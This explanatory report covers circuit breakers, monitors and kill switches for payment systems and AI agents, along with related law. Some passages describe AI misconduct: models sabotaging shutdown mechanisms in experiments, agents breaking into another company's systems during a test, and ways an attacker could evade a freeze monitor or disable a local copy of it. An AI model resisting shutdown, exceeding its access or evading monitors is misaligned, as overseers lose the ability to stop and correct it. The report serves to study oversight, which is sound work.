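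An obvious remedy for uncertainty about normal behaviour is to let the limit adjust itself. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) does this for networks of AI agents, with a variant of CUSUM that measures how far a statistic has risen above its normal average. The design adjusts the height automatically so that, in the long run, false alarms occur at a rate the operator chooses. Its analysis also finds that the delay grows at most in proportion to the height, as in the calculation above. (The published update rule appears to have an inequality the wrong way round, which would push the height up for ever. The proof uses the inequality in the right direction.)

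The operator still has to choose a suitable false alarm rate. At 100,000 payments a day, a rate of 1% per observation means 1,000 false alarms daily. Limiting them to one a year requires a rate of about one in 36 million, and a system would need years of healthy data to adjust itself to such a rare event. Continual adjustment also brings back the problem of gradual faults. If the flagged share rises slowly over several months, the limit can rise with it, so that the system treats the fault as normal.

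### Agents act at very different speeds

If a monitor's score fades with time, it depends on how fast actions arrive. An agent might repeat ten times a second an action that takes a person two minutes. Suppose each action adds one point to the score, and the score halves every minute. A clerk who acts every two minutes never gets above about 1.3 points, while the agent settles at about 870. With a limit of 10, the monitor would never trip for the clerk and would stay tripped for the agent, whether or not either had done anything wrong.

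*Bistable by Construction* (2026) analyses this mismatch and concludes that monitors calibrated in clock time cannot identify the right moment to intervene at the speed agents act. CUSUM avoids the problem because it subtracts a fixed amount per observation instead of letting the score fade by the minute, so its delay is measured in actions. The payment system takes 37 seconds to perform 42 actions, while the coding agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files would have taken about a tenth of a second.

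Counting by action also has a drawback, because a test that does not measure time cannot detect when an agent suddenly speeds up. If an agent is stuck in a loop, each of its actions may look harmless, and their pace may be the only sign of trouble. A breaker for agents should combine CUSUM with a simple limit on actions per minute.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* tests how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started to make a false claim in the middle of a text. Under the study's assumptions, no detector with a false alarm rate of 1% could have an average delay below about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The study's own detector, which learns the scores it feeds into CUSUM, took 11 to 13 tokens. A simpler method that judged each token separately took 31 tokens at the same false alarm rate.

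Adding up evidence therefore cut the delay by more than half. But those 11 to 13 tokens are an average over only the false claims that the detector caught, and they are roughly nine times the theoretical minimum. A reader following the text as it appears may have read the whole false claim before the alarm. For an agent, the same delay could be harmless if those tokens are part of a plan, or disastrous if they complete a command to delete a database.

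### AgentCity's deterministic freeze

*AgentCity* combines several of these signals. It describes an economy of AI agents with different owners, in which software called the Guardian can freeze any agent's task. The freeze is deterministic, meaning that fixed rules trigger it automatically and no language model decides whether to apply it.

The limits of 40 tool calls and 120 messages are fixed. They should stop an agent stuck in a loop, but they would also freeze one whose legitimate task needs 41 calls. The third limit is learned. The Guardian converts an agent's behaviour into numbers, measures how far they lie from the agent's usual pattern, and freezes the task if the distance exceeds two standard deviations.

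Two scorers, built on text-analysis models from OpenAI and Voyage AI, must agree on the deviation. Under the design's bell-curve assumption, one scorer alone would raise a false alarm in about one check in 44. If the two scorers' errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in about one check in 1,900. If they always erred together, the second scorer would make no difference. *AgentCity* lists independence as an assumption and recommends measuring it.

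Requiring both scorers to agree also makes real faults easier to miss. If each independently caught 90% of faults, both would catch only 81%. *AgentCity* warns of an attack that fools both scorers at once, but under this rule an attacker can avoid the freeze by fooling either one.

Only a person can lift a freeze. An agent's reputation, a score from 0 to 1,000 that starts at 500, determines how many freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop. An agent with a very poor reputation triggers the stop on its third freeze, a new agent on its fourth and one with a perfect reputation on its sixth. Freezes that a person has classified as false don't count. Raising the limit with reputation spares reliable agents some unnecessary stops, but it also gives a trusted agent more room to do damage if someone takes control of it.

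People set all these limits, and the agents cannot change them, although the agents write many of the economy's other rules. Software enforces the limits at machine speed. This arrangement is close to the dynamic safety envelope that Manheim could not find an example of in 2018, but so far it is mainly a proposal.

Enforcement also has a gap because the official record, kept on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls), can lag behind the agents' actions by a quarter of a second to about six seconds. A local copy of the freeze mechanism covers this interval, but it runs in the same environment as the agents' software, so a malicious program there could switch it off. At the deletion rate in the 48,000-file incident, an agent could destroy almost 2,900 files in six seconds.

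Nobody has yet shown that the limits are well chosen. *AgentCity* reports that its main experiments are still in progress, and its only completed trials are small pilots with five agents and simulated contracts. The published code also has a bug that a test might have caught. After an emergency stop, the program is supposed to double the 20-minute period over which it counts an agent's freezes, but the stored value it doubles starts at zero, so the period stays the same.

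The planned experiments will record how often the Guardian flags an agent, but none of their formal hypotheses is about the freeze limits. Even a successful result would not show whether 40 tool calls is a better limit than 20 or 200. To choose a limit, an operator would have to run the Guardian on records of healthy and faulty past work and count the false halts and missed errors at each setting.

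## Halting safely and starting again

After a circuit breaker trips, the operator still has to deal with unfinished work, find the fault and decide when the system may run again. A badly chosen halt can injure people or spread the disruption, so the procedures for halting and restarting need to be designed as carefully as the breaker's trigger.

### Closed, open and half-open

Software engineers often build a circuit breaker with three states, a design Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007), a book about keeping large software systems running. The breaker stops a program from repeatedly calling a failed service, because those calls tie up the program and make it harder for the service to recover. A closed electrical circuit carries current, so a closed breaker lets work through and an open one blocks it.

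While the breaker is closed, it monitors the trip signal. If the signal crosses the limit, the breaker opens and rejects all requests. After a set wait, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes and normal work resumes. If they fail, it opens again and the wait starts over.

Suppose the payment company's bad database update goes live at 9:00, and the CUSUM test for a fault of that size opens the breaker about 120 payments later, just before 9:02. By then 12 payments, one in ten, have gone to the wrong account, at a cost of $60,000. New payments join a queue that grows by 69 a minute. Staff find the update and reverse it at 10:30, when about 6,100 payments are waiting.

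The breaker now becomes half-open, and the company has to choose how many payments to try. If the repair has failed and one payment in ten is still wrong, a trial of ten payments would still have a 35% chance of containing no errors. The company needs 44 payments to bring that chance below 1%.

Somebody also has to check whether the trial payments are correct. A failed server is easy to detect because it doesn't respond, but the bank accepts a misdirected payment like any other. The anomaly detector isn't reliable enough for this check, because even if all 44 payments were correct, it would flag at least one of them more than a third of the time. A clerk should therefore compare the account numbers with a source that the update didn't change, such as the suppliers' contracts. This takes 22 minutes at 30 seconds per payment, and if the clerk does it before the money leaves, a failed repair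 loses no more money.

The trial succeeds and the breaker closes at 10:52, with about 7,700 payments waiting. Releasing them all at once would trip the limit of 200 payments a minute from the previous section. At 150 a minute, with new payments still arriving, the queue clears shortly before 12:30. A fault that was active for less than two minutes has disrupted payments for almost three and a half hours.

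Many software breakers become half-open on a timer, with nobody involved. This works when waiting can fix the fault, for instance when an overloaded server needs time to catch up, but waiting doesn't repair a database. If the payment breaker had restarted the system at full speed ten minutes after each trip, it would have done so seven times before 10:30. Each restart would have misdirected about 12 more payments, adding $420,000 to the loss.

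The alternative is a latching breaker, which stays open until a person resets it. An operator should use one when the fault is likely to outlast the wait. Stock exchanges don't need one for most halts. After a 7% fall, they resume trading in 15 minutes whatever the cause, because the pause is meant to give traders time to think and find buyers.

### How much to stop

A narrow halt does less damage than a broad one if it covers the fault. Suppose the bad update changed the records of suppliers who receive 12% of payments. Holding only their payments would have kept about 5,400 of the 6,100 waiting payments moving, saving $270,000 at $50 for each held payment. But at 9:02 nobody knew the update was to blame, and a wrong guess can make matters worse, as it did at Knight Capital. It is usually safer to stop broadly at first and narrow the halt as staff learn more.

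Engineers also have to build a way to stop part of a system before anyone needs to use it. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that British users lost access without warning.

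### When the monitor fails

A breaker can't trip if its monitor, the program that watches the signal, has crashed. Designers usually handle this with a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends every second or so to show that it is working. If the messages stop, the payment system can either halt or carry on without protection.

In the payment example, a halt costs $50 per held payment. Continuing to process payments during the bad-update fault costs an average of $500 per payment, because one in ten is wrong and each wrong one costs $5,000. So halting is worthwhile if the chance that such a fault is under way is more than one in ten. On an ordinary day the chance is far lower, so a crash with an unrelated cause doesn't justify a halt.

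The monitor's heartbeat may stop for a reason that also puts payments at risk. One bad update could crash the monitor and corrupt the supplier records together, in which case the missing heartbeat is evidence of a fault. An intruder who wants to steal money might also begin by disabling the monitor. But if the system always stops when the heartbeat does, anyone who can disable the monitor can shut down the company's payments. A second monitor on separate equipment reduces both risks. If that fails too, the system could continue at two payments a minute, which is slow enough for one clerk to check them all.

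### Actions already under way

A halt usually interrupts some actions partway through. The company's ledger may show a payment that the bank never received, or the bank may have sent the money without confirming it. If the system resends every unconfirmed payment when it restarts, it will pay some suppliers twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank can reject duplicates. The breaker should also let a payment in progress reach a point where the company's records match the bank's.

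Perez notes that abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release of material that operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. An AI agent moving a database may also need to be shut down in a set order. Stopping it after it copies the data but before it checks the copy could leave the company with two incomplete versions.

Once payments have completed, the breaker can only help staff work out which ones to reverse. The last time the CUSUM score was zero is a good estimate of when the fault started. In the example above, staff would need to examine roughly the last 120 payments before the halt, rather than the whole morning's.

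### Who may restart, and on what evidence

The people under most pressure to restart a system are often those who lose money while it is off, so it makes sense to give the decision to someone else, or at least require a second signature, and to agree in advance what evidence that person needs. For the payment company, the evidence could be a known cause, a repair and a clean trial.

Anthropic's two models returned in this way. According to Perez, the government had pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known, but trained a classifier to block it. The company then restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide return on 1 July. Perez says existing rules almost entirely neglect this kind of staged return tied to evidence. Of the forty AI governance instruments in his survey, only seven contain binding requirements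 about stopping, and none fully sets out when operation may resume.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a halted system of AI agents return to full operation only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. They also want procedures for resuming safely when a halt proves unwarranted. This case needs its own rule because staff can spend a long time searching for the cause of an alarm that arose by chance. The payment company could restart its system at a quarter of normal speed if two hours of searching find nothing and a trial of 44 payments is clean.

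### Safe states on the road

A safe state is the condition designers choose for a halted system because they expect it to do the least harm. Choosing one is easy for a payment system, because the money can stay where it is for a few hours. A car in traffic has no obvious safe state. If it stops in its lane, another car may hit it from behind, but to pull over, it has to keep moving after something has already gone wrong.

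On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise traced the movement to its collision detection software, which could make a car pull out of traffic after certain collisions when it should have stayed where it was. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

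Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape because it clears the lane. Here it was the wrong safe state, and the car chose it because it had misread the crash. A system that has just failed is likely to misdiagnose the failure, so its safe state should depend as little as possible on its diagnosis. After any collision that might involve a person, a car could stay still until a human had looked at the camera images. This would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, and it would be dangerous on a railway crossing. But following a rule with a few listed exceptions is much easier for the car than working out what it has hit.

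A restart also depends on honest records. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million because its first reports of the crash had left out the dragging. A regulator needs to know that a car moved again after a crash to judge whether a repair will keep that from happening again.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions. According to Waymo's account, published a few days later, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. The waiting cars then added to the congestion.

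As a hypothetical example, suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes 400 cars are waiting. The next car to ask, stopped in the middle of a junction, will wait 20 minutes for an answer.

Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable safe state for one car, but it works for a fleet only if the cars get stuck at different times. A power cut stops many of them at once. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to tell cars about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This removes many of the halts, but it also makes it less likely that a person will check a car's decision when it misjudges a junction.

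Any system that halts by asking for a person can flag more cases than people can review in time. If the payment company kept processing payments on the day of the bad update, its detector would flag about 10,400 of them, and reviewing those would take 87 hours instead of the usual nine. It is safe to hold a single doubtful payment for a clerk, but when thousands become doubtful together, it is better to stop processing payments and look for the common cause.

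### Graduated halts for AI agents

Two proposals for AI agents offer responses between doing nothing and stopping everything. One, by Tomašev and colleagues, concerns a marketplace in which many agents trade services. Its circuit breakers monitor for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a surge in new tools. The mildest response raises the cost of transactions for particular fast-moving agents or limits how often they can act. The strongest pauses all non-essential activity in the market.

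A higher transaction cost should restrain an agent that weighs costs against benefits, but an agent stuck in a loop may carry on until it runs out of money. Limits on speed are more dependable, though they don't reduce the losses incurred before a fault is confirmed. If the payment company slows its system to a tenth of normal speed at the first sign of trouble, the CUSUM test still needs about 120 payments to confirm the bad update. Those payments take 17 minutes instead of two, and the same 12 go astray. The lower speed saves money afterwards if the company keeps the system running while staff investigate. Half an hour of the fault costs about $1 million at full speed and $100,000 at a tenth of it.

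The strongest response also requires a list of essential activities, and every company with agents in the market will want its own activities included. Tomašev and colleagues don't say who would write the list. They suggest further emergency steps, such as switching off tools that let agents modify themselves. They have not tested any of these measures, which they propose for a large future network of agents rather than today's systems.

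The other proposal comes from *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework by IBM employees for governing individual agents. Its responses escalate from slowing down particular tool calls to pausing the agent, cutting it off from sensitive resources and finally activating a kill switch from which it can't recover. Separate "guardian agents" monitor the agent, so nobody has to rely on its reports about itself.

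Khan and colleagues also describe a restricted mode that keeps part of the service going. In their example, a hospital's agent tries to open the records of patients outside a doctor's care. The agent can then no longer make new queries or change data, but it can still summarise the charts it was authorised to see. This is a good safe state if the fault lies in which records the agent opens, but an agent that misreads charts will go on producing bad summaries.

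The framework's most distinctive idea is a formal guarantee about halting. An operator would commit to a maximum time to halt, a probability that the halt succeeds and the conditions for recovery. Khan and colleagues give the example of stopping any unauthorised attempt to read a patient's records within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability, but they don't report a system that achieves this.

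The value of such a guarantee depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the agent begins to misbehave, the guarantee covers both detection and stopping, and 200 milliseconds is very demanding. If it starts at the alarm, the guarantee is easier to meet but limits only the losses after the alarm. In the earlier example of a fault that makes a fifth of payments wrong, the company loses about $43,000 before the alarm, and cutting the time to stop from two seconds to 200 milliseconds would save about $2,000. An agent deleting 466 files a second would still delete about 93 files in 200 milliseconds.

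The reliability figure would also be hard to prove. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of halts succeed needs about 3,000 consecutive successes in testing. Khan and colleagues plan to test each agent on 50 to 100 scenarios. Even 100 successes in 100 tests would show, with the same confidence, only that at least about 97% of halts succeed. Operators could run thousands of automated tests of the halting mechanism, but they would learn little about faults that the test writers hadn't imagined.

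### Stopping a system that many parties control

A person can stop an escalator by pressing a button on it. Stopping a train is harder, Perez writes, because the halt affects other trains on the network and the operators have to coordinate it. He considers AI agents harder still. One company may have trained the model while another deploys it, a third runs the computers and several more provide the tools. Each can stop part of the activity, but often none can stop all of it, so a halt at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

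If the payment company's agent asks an accounting firm's agent to chase unpaid invoices, and that agent starts three more, switching off the first agent leaves the other four running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track every process that an agent starts or delegates, so that a halt can reach them all. They propose this for a single controlled marketplace, where it is feasible. On the open internet, the accounting firm would have to agree to share its records and obey the payment company's stop command.

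The party that can best see the harm may also not know whose agent is causing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from. Perez cites this episode to argue that several parties need both the power to stop an agent and access to the evidence that justifies stopping it.

Perez points out that a language model can't do anything alone. It produces a request, such as one to send an email, and an ordinary program carries it out. Operators can stop that program, whatever the model writes, by revoking its passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection.

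Models don't always cooperate with a shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Telling the models to allow the shutdown didn't reliably prevent this. Most of them resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's.

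These tests were artificial, and the models may have detected this. Perez contrasts them with a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, in which the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. He also describes an agent that obeyed a shutdown command too readily. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut down. It complied, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A stop command should therefore act on the program around the model, and that program should check who sent the command.

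Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives similar practical advice. On 20 August 2026 it published interim recommendations that formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends that organisations always run agents inside a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can reach, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It also recommends that they make it easy for outsiders to identify whose agent is contacting them, and that they be able to "pull the plug" on the agent immediately if anyone detects or reports an incident.

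A label identifying an agent's owner helps stop a runaway agent because the victim can contact the owner. This depends on honest owners, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox may no longer carry the label. An earlier NCSC statement warned that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected.

Many companies seem unprepared to follow this advice. Perez cites a review of thirty deployed agent systems, which found that most developers disclosed no internal safety testing and almost nothing about how to stop the systems. How easily a model can be stopped also depends on where it runs. Mondaq notes that a provider can cut users off from a model in a data centre, but stopping a copy on someone's own computer requires remote access, which the owner may block.

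### What the law requires

The most specific legal duties to stop an automated system apply to financial trading. A 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading requires investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, which makes it possible to halt orders from one source without halting the rest. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would still own the shares it had bought by mistake. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule is closer to a circuit breaker, because it requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits.

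The EU AI Act is broader and less precise. Article 14 requires providers to build a stop button or equivalent into high-risk systems, and it must halt them "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, and a car that pulls over after a collision might well have seemed to meet this requirement. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Perez complains that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

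Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a fail-safe. None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Perez finds that no American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year.

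Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable single capabilities and shut a model down completely. The department could order any of these steps after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or killing at least ten people through unintended conduct. Its orders would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry them out itself and preserve the model and its records. It might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. These provisions cover scope, evidence and the safe state more fully than the EU's.

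Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would create a kill switch rather than a circuit breaker. Companies would have 15 days to notify the department of an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so officials might learn of it late. Notice on that schedule could help against a danger that lasts for weeks, but the company's own safeguards would have to handle the first minutes. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover a breach that begins in a company's own tests.

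Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide whether to use the kill switch. In September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Switching off a program that checks for dangerous drug combinations could harm patients, which is a reason to require a safe fallback along with the switch.

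The related FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, was reworking it in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

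Members of Britain's House of Lords proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports. The government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. President Trump said before the elections that he would veto Democratic bills, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests he may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

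## How agreement checks work

Voting and agreement checks both put the same case to several models, but an agreement check passes the case to a person if too few of the models agree. Voting always produces an answer, so the share of correct answers is enough to judge it. Judging an agreement check requires both its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides by itself, and the error rate among those decisions.

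Coverage and error rate can each mislead on their own. A check that released one easy case in 1,000 would probably make no errors, but a person would have to decide the other 999. Naik's check on exam questions had a coverage of 58% and an error rate of about 4%.

### Settling prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on events, such as whether a bill will become law, and somebody must later decide whether the event happened. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave this job to three language models and tried both voting and agreement. The test used 1,189 yes-or-no questions that the American exchange Kalshi had already settled. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the thesis calls GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

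Voting hardly helped. The best single model was right on 82.4% of the questions and the majority on 82.9%, a difference of six questions. Three models this accurate would have reached about 91% if their errors had been independent. Requiring agreement made much more difference:

| Answers released without a person | Coverage | Share right | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| All majority answers | 100% | 82.9% | 203 |
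| Unanimous answers | 82.3% | 88.3% | 114 |
| Unanimous answers with high confidence | 47.4% | 97.9% | 12 |

Disagreement among the models was a good warning of error. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. But 114 of the 203 errors were unanimous, so no voting rule could have caught them. The models' stated confidence helped with these, because unanimous answers with above-median confidence were far more reliable than the rest.

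The strictest rule also left 626 questions for a person, even though the majority had been right on about 70% of them. The 97.9% figure may be less certain than one would expect from the number of questions, because they came from only 703 separate markets.

### Choosing the checkers

The simplest agreement check is to ask one model the same question several times. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) ran small open models five times on each question, adding random noise to their internal states so that the runs would diverge. On 1,000 grade-school maths problems, one model was right 62.0% of the time in an ordinary run. Its five noisy runs all agreed on only 31.4% of the problems, but 95.2% of those agreed answers were right. Releasing only those answers would let through about 15 wrong ones and withhold answers to roughly 320 problems that the model would have solved in an ordinary run.

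Running a model repeatedly can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models built by different companies. It scores each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

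Using five models raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15, but had a smaller effect on a check's accuracy. At 80% coverage, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

A second model can also check an answer without producing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and another read the answer. The reading model assigns a probability to each token, and low probabilities mean that it would have expected something else. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *p_T*, the disagreement score is:

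*score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)*

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10. In Gorbett and Jana's example, a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the reading model gives that year a low probability. The method needs no extra training and no examples that people have marked as right or wrong.

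Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models from a set of seven small ones, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Their main baseline was the answering model's own uncertainty, which doesn't flag confident errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the disagreement score averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the baseline, and did better in 12 of 15 pairs. Even so, a right answer would get a higher disagreement score than a wrong one about 27% of the time.

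The advantage did not hold everywhere. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the answering model's own uncertainty did slightly better than the disagreement score, at 0.78 against 0.75. For one pair of about equally accurate models, the disagreement score fell to 0.42 on trivia with a supporting text, which is worse than chance.

Gorbett and Jana also compared several ways of checking an answer, using pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first. The table gives the average AUROC for each:

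| Check | MMLU | Trivia without a text | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Have the second model read the answer (disagreement score) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Compare ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Have the second model answer separately and compare | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Separate answers were best or nearly best on all three tests. Their lead was largest in maths, where a wrong solution can look plausible until someone reworks the problem. Reading an answer takes less computing than writing one, because a model can read the whole answer in a single pass but needs a pass for every token it writes. For high-stakes decisions, the extra computing for separate answers is usually justified.

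If the second model is more accurate, however, the company might do better to let it make the decision. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, for example, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro agreed on 257 of 321 questions from the American medical licensing exam, and 94.9% of the agreed answers were right. That was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the whole set. With so few questions the comparison could have missed a modest improvement, but requiring agreement would have meant holding back 64 questions, which is a lot for a gain that small.

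A model can be a useful checker without being stronger than the model it checks. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found that models of similar size from different families checked each other as well as much stronger models did. On trivia, a stronger checker helped, probably because it had learned facts that the first model hadn't.

### Giving them the case

Checkers should answer before they see one another's answers. Kota also tested a version in which the models read each other's reasoning and could then revise their answers. Its accuracy was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to models persuading one another of wrong answers.

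The thesis's own counts don't support this explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed after the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so the debate had little effect on accuracy. A net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of almost seven percentage points. The models must have been less accurate before the debate began, perhaps because this version used different prompts.

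Debate made agreement less informative. The models were right 80.2% of the time when they agreed from the start, but 56.9% of the time when they agreed only after the debate. A check that treated both kinds of agreement equally would release many doubtful answers.

The checkers also need good evidence, preferably from different sources. Kota gave all three models the same web pages. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned him, so all three models answered no. For a payment, one checker could compare the account number with the supplier's contract, and another could compare it with past bank records.

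Kota's models had to answer yes or no even when the evidence was inadequate. Kota suggests letting them abstain, which could have sent some of the unanimous errors to a person. In the payment example, a checker that can't find the contract should report this, and the system shouldn't count its reply as approval.

### What counts as the same answer

Software can easily compare two yes-or-no answers or two numbers. Jerge and Evans counted answers as the same only if they matched exactly. This suits maths problems, but it would treat "$5,000" and "5000 US dollars" as a disagreement. The payment company can avoid this by having each checker fill in separate fields for the account number, amount and currency. Software can then convert the entries to a standard format and compare them.

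Some facts need a more flexible rule. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two models extract 384 pieces of information from eight papers on knee surgery. Two answers counted as the same if they had the same wording or meaning and any figures were complete and identical. The models agreed on 342 items, and both were fully right on 315 of these, so about 8% of the agreed answers were incomplete.

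According to the paper's abstract, at least one model was fully right on 95.1% of the items, but the figures in the results table add up to 88.3%. Neither figure would measure how well an agreement check works, because the software can't determine which answer is right when two differ.

For longer text, Hamidieh and colleagues convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measure how close the answers are. This works best when a question has only one right answer. Two good summaries of a news article can emphasise different things, so a low similarity score doesn't mean that either is wrong. For payments, a misleadingly high score is more dangerous. Two instructions that differ by one digit in the account number have almost the same meaning, but only one pays the right supplier. Critical details therefore need to match exactly, even if the rest of the text doesn't.

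### The voting rule

Suppose the payment company adds two more detectors, for a total of three. Each misses 5% of wrong payments and flags 1% of right ones, and their errors are independent. The company must choose how many detectors have to flag a payment before it holds the payment.

If any one of the three can hold a payment, a wrong payment gets through only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A correct payment goes out only if all three pass it, so the probability of a false hold is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. Letting any one of them hold a payment is the same as requiring unanimous approval, the rule Naik used.

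If two checkers must object, a wrong payment gets through when all three miss it or when exactly two do. Any one of the three could be the checker that catches it, so there are three ways for exactly two to miss it:

*missed errors = 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.725%*

*false holds = 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.03%*

If all three must object, a single miss is enough to release a wrong payment. The probability of a missed error is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, while that of a false hold is 0.01³, or 0.0001%. With 100,000 payments a day, 100 of them wrong, the rules compare as follows:

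| Checkers needed to hold a payment | Wrong payments missed | Right payments held | Wrong payments released per day | All payments held per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0125% | 2.97% | 0.01 | 3,067 |
| Two | 0.725% | 0.03% | 0.7 | 129 |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 14 | 86 |

The company's original detector, working alone, releases 5 wrong payments a day and holds 1,094 in total. Requiring two objections out of three improves both figures. But real models often fail on the same cases, so the company should expect more missed errors than the table shows.

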